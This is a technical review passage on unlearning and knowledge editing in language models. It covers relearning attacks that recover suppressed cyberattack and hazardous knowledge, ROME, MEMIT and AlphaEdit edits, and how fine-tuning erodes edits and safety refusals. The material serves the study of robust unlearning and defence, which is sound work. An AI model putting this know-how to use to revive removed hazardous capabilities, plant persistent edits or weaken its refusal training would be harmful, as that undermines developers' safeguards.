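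Pruning may also cause the move that researchers observe, because a concept can't return to neurons that have been removed. Chhabra and colleagues left the components in place when they disrupted GPT-2 small's ability to complete a span of years with a later year, by training it on corrupted examples. After they retrained the model for three epochs on correct examples, the attention heads that had dropped out of the circuit returned to it, and an MLP layer they examined closely regained its original function. A developer checking whether a suppressed ability has come back should therefore look first at its old location if those components still exist, and search the whole model again if they don't.

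## What unlearning leaves inside a network

Developers use unlearning more often than pruning to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as a person's phone number or facts useful for a cyberattack. Unlearning changes the weights but keeps every component. Ideally, the result would match a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, but retraining a large model is too expensive. An unlearned model may still contain the targeted facts even if it fails every question about them.

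### Three families of methods

The simplest methods raise the model's loss on a "forget set" of unwanted texts. In the notation of Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, gradient ascent minimises the average log-probability of the texts $x$ in the forget set $D_f$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

A log-probability can fall without limit, so gradient ascent can go on damaging the model long after the model has stopped producing the text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) avoids some of this damage. It treats the forget set as the rejected answers in DPO and leaves out the preferred ones:

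$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

For each text, NPO's gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2\sigma(\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}))$. With $\beta=1$, this factor starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the text's probability is a tenth of its original value, so NPO weakens the update as the text becomes less likely. Developers usually also train on a "retain set" of material that the model should keep. Gradient ascent combined with this training is called gradient difference.

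Another family of methods scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations $\mathbf{h}(t)$ at each token $t$ towards a fixed random vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$ by minimising $\|\mathbf{h}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2$, and penalises changes to activations on harmless text. MLP Breaking compares an MLP layer's output with its original output $\mathbf{h}_o(t)$:

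$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLP}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\sum_{t\in x}\max\!\left(0,\frac{\mathbf{h}(t)\cdot\mathbf{h}_o(t)}{\|\mathbf{h}_o(t)\|^2}\right)\right]$$

Each term is 1 while the output is unchanged and reaches 0 once the output is at right angles to the original.

Localised methods first choose the weights that seem to hold the knowledge, then change only those. They can use any of the losses above, or directly calculate new values for the chosen weights.

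### Three outcomes that look the same from outside

If an unlearned model no longer answers questions about the removed facts, its weights may be in any of three states.

| Outcome | Weights that held the knowledge | Rest of the network | Effect of brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed in place | still hold it | no longer uses it | knowledge can return |
| Held elsewhere | no longer hold it | holds it in a form the model doesn't use | knowledge can return |
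| Gone | no longer hold it | doesn't hold it | knowledge returns only if the model is taught it again |

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines the last outcome precisely. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, ordinary training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights afterwards no longer depend on which year was true. Formally, the mutual information $I(U(\theta);Y)$ must be zero, where $Y$ is the true answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so researchers look for signs that the information is still there.

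### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

One such sign is how easily the knowledge returns. But as with pruned models, retraining on the removed facts may simply teach them again. Deeb and Roger therefore made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They chose facts that don't help in guessing the others, such as the dates of different events, so correct answers on the held-out facts must come from something already in the weights.

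The test can work because unlearning often trains a model to suppress a set of facts as a group, so retraining it on some of them can also bring back the rest.

Deeb and Roger used gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to try to make Llama 3 8B unlearn facts from pretraining. The facts included dates of twentieth-century events and answers to exam questions and questions about hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger then retrained both the unlearned model and the original on some of the facts and tested them on the rest. For every method, the unlearned model was at least 88% as accurate as the original on these held-out facts, as long as unlearning had reduced its accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Retraining still brought back the event dates when RMU was so strong that accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

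The 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model gets 65% of four-option questions right, 88% of that is about 57%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model has regained 32 of the 40 points it had above chance, or about 80%.

The results differed for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it random birthdays for invented people, then tried to make it unlearn them. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining brought accuracy on the held-out birthdays to less than 35%. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached 31% after the same retraining, so these two methods seem to have removed nearly everything, but RMU did not. Fine-tuned facts may be easier to remove because fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, and unlearning tests that rely on invented facts may overstate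 how well a method works.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can detect knowledge they knew to be present. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays and keep others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the others. The frozen layers still held the birthdays, so the unlearning had only suppressed them. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the rest of them back to 83%.

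However, failing to recover knowledge by retraining doesn't prove that it is gone. If each fact were hidden separately, for instance in a different layer, retraining on some facts might not recover the others.

### When relearning uses the same data

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) studied relearning on a larger scale, but with a less decisive test. It sorted unlearning into four regimes according to whether it also damaged other abilities and whether relearning reversed it. Yi-6B started with 78.9% accuracy on the texts it was to forget. A single unlearning request lowered that by up to about 20 points, depending on the method and learning rate, and one pass of fine-tuning on the same texts usually brought it back to around 77%.

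After 100 successive requests, two models could look equally ruined and recover very differently:

| Gradient ascent, 100 requests | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on retain set | Forget set after relearning | Retain set after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Lower learning rate | 9.1% | 6.2% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| Higher learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

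The difference was already visible in the activations before relearning. A measure of the shift in average activations was 11.5 for the model that later recovered and 133 for the other. A collapse in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much of the network has changed.

The main runs retrained the models on the forget set itself, so the recovered accuracy could reflect surviving knowledge or new learning. Some models ended above their original accuracy, at up to 83.8%. New learning is a simpler explanation for this than Xu and colleagues' suggestion that unlearning followed by relearning can strengthen useful features. The texts were research abstracts and computer code, which a model can probably predict fairly well without having seen those particular examples, so part of what returned may have been a general ability to predict such text.

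Xu and colleagues also report one case of forgetting that seemed irreversible. After 50 requests with a localised method called WAGLE, accuracy on the forget set was 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set had also fallen by 14 points. Fine-tuning on unrelated data is also a weaker test of whether forgetting can be reversed than fine-tuning on the forget set, and in their main experiments even a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

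*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Suriyakumar and colleagues in which fine-tuning image generators on seemingly unrelated images brought back concepts that developers had erased. If the new images didn't show the concept, the model can't have learned it from them, so some trace must have survived. A developer who erases a concept and then releases the model can't count on it staying erased, even if later users aren't trying to restore it.

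### What a successful probe proves

Researchers can use a probe to look for removed knowledge without retraining the network. Gao and colleagues probed image classifiers that had unlearned one or more classes of image. Most of the layers in these classifiers turn an image into a list of features. The final layer has a weight vector for each class and outputs the class whose vector best matches the features. Gao and colleagues froze the earlier layers and trained a new final layer, the probe, on labelled images of every class, including the forgotten ones.

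After several unlearning methods, the networks almost never predicted the forgotten classes, but the new final layer often classified them nearly as accurately as before. Gao and colleagues ran the same probe on a network trained from scratch without those classes, which is supposed to be the ideal result of unlearning. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes for the original network, this retrained control and two unlearning methods. "Random labels" trains the network on wrong labels for the forgotten images, and NegGrad+ is a form of gradient difference.

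| Classes forgotten | Original | Never trained on them | Random labels | NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.0% | 77.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% |
| 1 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.0% | 85.2% | 79.0% | 67.2% |
| 20 of 200 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 66.1% | 30.4% | 57.8% | 54.7% |

In the first row, a probe identified the missing class 77% of the time in a network trained without it. Features that a network learns from birds and ships can also help separate aeroplanes from other images, and the probe learns the name "aeroplane" from its own training labels. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that a network has retained knowledge. A better measure is how much higher the probe scores on the unlearned network than on the control.

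By that measure, the evidence for retained knowledge is mixed. With 20 of 200 classes forgotten, the methods that cut the network's own accuracy on those classes below 10% left probe accuracy at 55 to 61%, compared with 30% for the control. With one class of 100 forgotten, probe accuracy was below the control's for every method. That result is also the noisiest, because one CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images.

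Another experiment by Gao and colleagues gives clearer evidence of suppression. They applied the unlearning methods to the final layer alone, leaving the features unchanged. On CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ then reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and kept it at 93.1% on the others, about the same as when it could change the whole network. In an idealised version of the problem, Gao and colleagues prove that the forgotten class's weight vector ends up pointing directly away from that class's average features. The network can still distinguish aeroplanes from other classes, but its final layer never outputs that label.

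A failed probe is also inconclusive. Deeb and Roger note that probes on language models treated with RMU don't reach high accuracy, although users can still extract the knowledge with suitable prompts. The information can be in the weights without appearing in the activations when the model processes an ordinary question.

### Changes that relearning undoes easily

Xiao and colleagues investigated why relearning works so quickly. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and computed the principal components of its MLP activations. The first component is the direction in which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

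Gradient ascent and the other unlearning methods they tested mostly changed the activations along the dominant components. To measure how much of this change relearning undid, they compared the activations before unlearning ($\mathbf{h}_o$), after unlearning ($\mathbf{h}_u$) and after relearning ($\mathbf{h}_r$) along each component $\mathbf{v}_k$:

$$\text{recovery}_k=\frac{(\mathbf{h}_u-\mathbf{h}_r)\cdot\mathbf{v}_k}{(\mathbf{h}_u-\mathbf{h}_o)\cdot\mathbf{v}_k}$$

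If an activation along some component was 10, fell to 2 during unlearning and rose to 9.2 during relearning, it regained 7.2 of the 8 it lost, so the recovery is 0.9. Recovery was often above 0.9 for the dominant components and much lower for the minor ones.

Using a linear approximation of training, they derive a formula for the recovery after $T$ steps of relearning, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along component $k$ and $c$ is a constant:

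$$\text{recovery}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1. By the time relearning has undone 95% of the change along the first, it has undone only 3% along the second. The formula assumes that the relearning data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set, which is likely when both datasets cover the same subject.

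Xiao and colleagues then removed the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that unlearning had to act mainly on the minor ones. They tested this with and without CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates. The test was again to retrain on 80% of the facts and ask about the other 20%. These are the results on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks, on which the original model scored 57.6%:

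| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking, minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Targeting minor components helped only a little by itself, and most of the improvement came from CIR. To test whether it mattered which directions they removed, the researchers kept CIR and removed 32 middle-ranking or 32 random directions instead of the 32 dominant ones. Accuracy after relearning was 36.9% with the middle-ranking directions removed and 37.6% with the random ones, about the same as with CIR alone.

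The gap between 37.2% and 31.6% may be partly noise. Deeb and Roger's version of such a test set had 157 held-out questions, which gives each score a standard error of nearly 4 points. But after relearning, the combination also had the lowest accuracy on questions about biology and event dates, and targeting minor components reduced the rebound in Gemma and Qwen models too. In the hazardous-knowledge tests, general knowledge barely fell, from 65.1% to 64.7% on a standard exam benchmark.

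### Suppressed in place or held elsewhere

Retraining can show that knowledge survived unlearning, but finding where it survived requires examining the components that held it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this for hundreds of concepts in two open language models. The researchers looked for MLP output vectors that promote words related to a single concept, and compared these "concept vectors" before and after unlearning. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors and worked mostly by stopping the model from using them. When the researchers ablated the vectors directly, the model lost the associated knowledge and became harder to trick into revealing it.

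This is suppression in place, like that of GPT-2's toxic neurons after DPO. The recovery measurements of Xiao and colleagues also suggest this, because relearning moved the activations back along the same directions that unlearning had moved them. But the measurements are weaker evidence about any particular fact, since the dominant components reflect patterns shared by many texts.

None of these studies shows that unlearning moved knowledge to a new location. To show that, researchers would have to find that the original weights no longer held a fact, that other weights now did, and that ablating those other weights removed it again. Unlearning is also less likely than pruning to cause such a move, because it leaves the original neurons in place, and a small change can be enough to bring them back into use.

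### Does it help to unlearn in the right place?

If knowledge mostly stays where it was, a developer might get better results by changing the weights that hold it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) tested this with facts about which sport an athlete plays. Earlier work suggested that some MLP layers first look up the sport and add it to the residual stream at the athlete's name, and that later components then extract it and turn it into an answer.

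Many localisation methods rank components by their effect on the answer, so they tend to pick out the extraction stage. A model edited there still looks up the original sport, and a different question may retrieve it by another route. Guo and colleagues therefore edited the lookup layers. To find them, they trained probes to predict the sport from each layer and noted where accuracy rose quickly. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they replaced the correct sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones.

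They then retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half of these athletes and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the original answers came back when the edit had targeted components with a large effect on the output, compared with about 20% when it had targeted the lookup layers. The lookup edits also carried over far better to multiple-choice questions.

Guo and colleagues also used probes to check which sport the edited models represented. Unlike the image probes, these couldn't learn the answers for the edited athletes, because they were trained only on athletes who had not been edited. In models where the parts to edit were chosen by their effect on the output, the probes still detected the original sport in early layers for almost all the edited athletes. In models edited at the lookup stage, they mostly detected the new sport.

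The relearning result comes from only one kind of task. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, retraining the model on half of them revealed what the other half played. On a broader set of facts, no method allowed any relearning, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided having to find the right weights by choosing them in advance. They took a model that knew a set of facts to be kept and taught it further facts by training only a random 10% of its MLP output vectors. Then they unlearned the further facts, either in the same vectors or in a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two models, using the same vectors gave no reliable advantage in the trade-off between forgetting and keeping other knowledge (every p-value was above 0.3). With NPO in Llama-3.1-8B,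 for example, the score for this trade-off was 0.619 with the same vectors and 0.625 with different ones.

When Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to the wrong vectors, the vectors that had learned the facts did not change. The model can only have been suppressing the facts, yet it scored as well as a model edited in the right vectors. In another run, they trained the model to match the MLP outputs of one that had never learned the facts. Changing the wrong vectors worked about as well as changing the right ones, so a check of the activations could also miss facts that were still stored. The study did not include a relearning test, which might have distinguished the two cases.

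*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) did include a recovery test. The researchers planted invented personal details in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They assigned each group of people a random 5% of most of the model's weights and trained only those weights on that group's data. They then used AUC to measure how well each unlearning method's changes picked out the right weights. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, an NPO variant called SimNPO, scored 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Yet SimNPO made the model appear to forget almost as well as gradient difference confined to the correct weights, which scored 0.915.

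The two differed more after Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other people's details and questioned them repeatedly. The model unlearned in the correct weights leaked the fewest email addresses, but for phone numbers and driving licences it was no more resistant than the SimNPO model. The methods differed in both their losses and the weights they edited, so gradient difference confined to the wrong weights would be a cleaner control.

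These results fit those of Lee and colleagues if the location matters little for a model's output immediately after unlearning but more for what later training can bring back. Evidence for the effect on later training is still limited. It covers one type of fact, from Guo and colleagues, and one type of personal detail, from Boglioni and colleagues.

Localised methods may have another advantage, as *CLUE* (2025) reports that they preserve a model's other abilities much better than methods that fine-tune the whole network. But Lee and colleagues found that updating a random 10% of the vectors worked at least as well as updating the 10% chosen by any of three localisation methods. The benefit may come from changing fewer weights, whether or not they are the right ones.

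Accurate localisation may not identify the best weights to change. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this on 36 planted facts in *Storage Is Not Strategy*. They located the storage almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.981, but the storage location was the better place to unlearn the fact in only 17 cases, about what chance would give. The weights they selected by predicted effect also depended on the loss. Only about 14% of the weights chosen for either NPO or SimNPO were chosen for both.

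Because unlearning changes the network, Qian and colleagues also let their method revise its choice of weights partway through. In 12 comparisons with gradient difference, revising the choice helped six times and made no difference six times, with a median gain close to zero. The lack of losses is unsurprising, since the method could keep its original choice if the alternatives did worse. In most of these runs, an outdated choice of weights accounted for little or none of the problem.

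## Whether locating a fact tells an editor where to change it

Unlearning tries to remove a fact from a model, while knowledge editing replaces it with a new one. Many editing methods first locate the fact and then change the weights there. If the model then gives the new answer, this doesn't prove that it stored the old one in that place, because an editor could overwrite a fact from several places other than the one that holds it. Later training could also undo the change wherever the editor made it. Where a model stores a fact, where an editor can change it, and whether the change lasts are separate questions that each need their own evidence.

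### How locate-then-edit methods work

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, located facts by causal tracing, which runs a model three times:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors that represent the words "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes less likely.
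3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation, at one token and layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. They also conjectured that any one of these layers could store a given fact equally well.

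To test this, they built an editing method called ROME (rank-one model editing), which treats the output matrix $W$ of one MLP layer as a memory. The key $\mathbf{k}$ is the activations of the layer's neurons at the end of the subject's name, and the value $W\mathbf{k}$ is what the layer adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME averages the key over short texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a value $\mathbf{v}_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key $\mathbf{k}_*$ produces the new value:

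$$\hat W=W+\frac{(\mathbf{v}_*-W\mathbf{k}_*)\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\top}\mathbf{k}_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records which directions keys usually take in Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse makes the change depend mostly on directions that other keys rarely take.

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each, $C$ is the identity matrix, and the two numbers in a value favour "Seattle" and "Paris" respectively. The Space Needle's key is (1, 0), its old value is (1, 0) and its new value is (0, 1). Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, has the key (0, 1). The edit is then

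$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The Space Needle now gives "Paris", and Pike Place Market still gives "Seattle". But the edit also moved the output for a third Seattle landmark, with the key (0.6, 0.8), from (1.4, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), which is part of the way to "Paris".

MEMIT, a later method, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, modified its formula to protect other facts more strictly. The two updates to a layer's matrix are

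$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}}=RK_1^{\top}\left(K_pK_p^{\top}+K_1K_1^{\top}+K_0K_0^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}}=RK_1^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P+K_1K_1^{\top}P+I\right)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, and $K_0$ holds keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts to protect. $R$ is the difference between the desired values and the current ones. MEMIT weighs damage to the protected facts against success on the new ones. AlphaEdit's matrix $P$ removes any part of the change that would act on the protected keys, except in directions where those keys are almost zero. In the toy example, if Pike Place Market's key is the only protected one, an edit can depend only on a key's first number.

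After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, 98.9% of AlphaEdit's edits had succeeded, compared with 65.7% of MEMIT's. The score for leaving similar facts unchanged was 89.5% before editing, 67.9% after AlphaEdit and 51.6% after MEMIT.

### Tracing a fact does not predict where to edit it

If editing works because it changes the place where a fact is stored, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT normally edit.

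The researchers edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If the probability went from 0.2 to 0.9, for example, the score was 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. They then predicted the scores from the edited layer and the tracing effect at that layer. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13).

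ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship with other measures of success, including whether the edit held when they rephrased the question. They also tried four other editing tasks, each closer in some way to what tracing measures:

- **Tracing reversal** makes the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
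- **Fact erasure** lowers the probability of the true answer.
- **Fact amplification** raises the probability of the true answer.
- **Fact forcing** makes the model give the true answer even when the subject is noisy.

The experiments on these tasks used ROME, MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more to explain, but adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing, a task that has little practical use but closely copies the tracing procedure. Even for that task, an editor would have done better by always using an early or middle layer than by following the tracing result for each fact.

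Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to do so, which resembles Meng's conjecture about the middle layers. If so, an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. They find this puzzling, because later layers need the right information from earlier ones. Tracing may still be informative about facts in general. For example, it highlighted the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

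### What a successful edit proves

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit is evidence of location. They studied truthfulness, which is a general behaviour and not a stored fact, in Alpaca-7B. An earlier method had used probes to find the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads that best separated true from false answers. Adding a difference of means to these heads' outputs made the model more truthful. When Wang and Veitch did the same at 16 random heads, the edit worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect.

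That looks like good evidence that the 16 heads are special. But the same activations determined both which heads to edit and what to add to them. At a head where true and false answers are hard to separate, the difference of means is mostly noise, so a poor result could reflect a poor edit. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads $H$:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{edited}}=\mathbf{x}+(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{o})\sum_{h\in H}W_h\mathbf{b}_h$$

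Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream after a layer, $\mathbf{o}$ contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the stream. Training adjusted $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}_h$ to make truthful answers more likely relative to untruthful ones, much as DPO does.

With these edits, random sets of heads were often as effective as the 16 that probes selected, and both did about as well as training the output weights of every head. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the results of training every head, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

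An editor can therefore control a behaviour from a place that has no special connection with it. This is possible because later layers receive only the sum in the residual stream, so a useful vector can have the same effect whichever head adds it. But 19 of the 24 heads did not match the full training, so the result doesn't show that all heads are interchangeable. The edits were also less local than they seem, because they wrote only through the chosen heads but their strength, $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{o}$, depended on every head in the layer. The study covers one behaviour in one model, but one example is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't prove localisation. To prove it, an editor would also need to show that comparable edits elsewhere fail.

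### The right place may reduce side effects

Even if an editor can overwrite a fact from many places, some may be better than others. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Precise Localization of Memories* that causal tracing is too coarse. For example, after ROME changed the actor Jean Smart's occupation to "cello teacher", Llama 2 also gave a Czech birthplace for her. Their method, FiNE, roughly estimates each neuron's direct effect by multiplying its activation by the amount its output vector raises the answer's logit. It then edits only the output vectors of about 20 high-scoring neurons per fact.

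After FiNE made the same change, Llama 2 still gave Smart's birthplace as Seattle. To check how much the choice of location mattered, Pan and colleagues repeated both methods without it, using random neurons for FiNE. These are their results for Llama 2:

| Method | Edit succeeds | Edit holds when the subject has another name | Other facts about the subject stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 72.2% | 49.1% |
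| ROME without localisation | 96.8% | 70.2% | 62.9% |
| FiNE | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| FiNE with random neurons | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% |

FiNE kept most of its advantage in protecting other facts when it edited random neurons instead of the chosen ones. That advantage probably comes from making a smaller change, since FiNE alters about 97,000 weights in this model and ROME alters 45 million. The choice of neurons mattered more for whether the edit held when the subject was called by another name. In Llama 3, editing the chosen neurons protected other facts somewhat better than editing random ones (90.5% against 84.1%). In GPT-J it did not, but random neurons also produced fewer successful edits, which makes side effects less likely.

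The choice of layer seems to affect side effects more than success. When Pan and colleagues restricted FiNE to layer 5 of Llama 2, 80.2% of the other facts stayed the same, compared with 95.4% for layer 25. At least 99% of edits succeeded at both layers. This supports a modest defence of localisation, that finding a good place to edit helps the edit generalise and changes fewer other facts, even though editing many other places would also produce the new answer.

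### Whether an edit survives further training

An edit has a definite location in the weights. ROME's change follows such a regular pattern that *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to identify the edited layer from it. But knowing which layer was edited may not help a developer preserve the edit.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, fine-tuned edited models on general question-answering tasks. They tested 254 combinations of models, editing methods and training methods. Edits usually became less reliable. The table shows how often models gave the new answer after 1,000 edits from a question-answering dataset, before and after fine-tuning with LoRA:

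| Model | MEMIT, before | MEMIT, after | AlphaEdit, before | AlphaEdit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.1% | 84.5% | 99.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 77.9% | 43.5% | 93.1% | 54.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 46.5% | 93.2% | 50.5% |

In some runs on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, AlphaEdit's success rate fell more than MEMIT's, but it started higher and still finished ahead. In other runs, however, fine-tuning all the weights of GPT-2 XL cut AlphaEdit's success rate from 93.1% to 24.7%, while MEMIT's rose slightly.

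Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is vulnerable because it stores edits in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, so the fine-tuning loss doesn't penalise changes there. But something must still cause those changes, and plain gradient descent might not. A training example with key $\mathbf{k}$ changes the matrix by some vector times $\mathbf{k}^{\top}$, which doesn't alter the matrix's output for keys at right angles to $\mathbf{k}$. If the fine-tuning examples never used AlphaEdit's directions, training the edited matrix this way would leave the edits intact. The examples may use those directions, LoRA may disturb them because its updates follow a different rule, or the damage may come from other layers.

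The toy example shows how changes in other layers could undo the edit. If fine-tuning alters an earlier layer so that the Space Needle's key changes from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the edited matrix produces (0.8, 0.6). "Seattle" is then ahead again, even though the edited weights have not changed.

Cheng and colleagues tested this possibility by fine-tuning only some layers of Llama 2 after AlphaEdit had edited it. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one.

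| Layers fine-tuned | Success, 100 edits | Success, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| All | 98.0% | 90.55% |
| Only the edited layers | 66.0% | 57.8% |
| Only the unedited layers | 72.0% | 60.3% |

In the printed results, tuning only the unedited layers damaged more edits than tuning all layers. The researchers explain this by saying that edits depend on many layers working together, and that each layer changes more when fewer are trained. They don't report how much each layer's weights changed, and their own test on GPT-J goes against the explanation. By that explanation, tuning only the few edited layers should have done the most damage, but it lowered success after 100 MEMIT edits only from 99.1% to 95.8%. Tuning all layers lowered it to 89.9%, and tuning only the unedited layers lowered it to 86.4%.

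The surprising result may also be a mistake in the table. For the same model, editing method and type of fine-tuning, the paper's main results give success rates of 61.0% and 56.9% when all layers are tuned. The main results also include the figures 98.0% and 90.55%, but for GPT-2 XL. If the main results are right, tuning all the layers of Llama 2 damaged the most edits, as one would expect. The study's headline figure, that fine-tuning reversed 25.27% of AlphaEdit's successful edits in GPT-J, should also be treated with caution. The overall success rate in that run fell from 89.8% to 50.0%, so at least 44% of the successful edits must have failed, unless the two figures define success differently.

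The last row of the table doesn't depend on this comparison. Fine-tuning only the unedited layers still lowered success from 96% to 72%, so a developer can't preserve an edit just by freezing the layers that contain it. A developer also can't rely on fine-tuning to remove malicious edits, because most edits in GPT-J survived it, and losing an edit doesn't always restore the correct answer. In one case, an edit changed the model's answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

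Cheng and colleagues did not compare edits made in different places, so their study doesn't show whether a better location would have made the edits last. Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence that it might. When they changed which sport a model associated with an athlete, the edits resisted retraining better if they were made in the layers that look up the sport. But that retraining was designed to reverse the edits, and nobody has shown that the same advantage holds under ordinary fine-tuning.

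## Freezing, anchoring and spreading the mechanism of refusal

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, often makes it more willing to answer harmful requests. If refusal had a stable location, a developer could prevent this by protecting that location during training. Researchers have tried freezing the weights that matter most for refusal and penalising changes along the refusal direction. Others have trained a model to refuse without its original safety neurons, so that it depends less on any one location.

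### Freezing the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights behind refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each weight $w$, they estimated how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on a set of refusals would change if they set the weight to zero:

$$I(w)=\left|\,w\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right|$$

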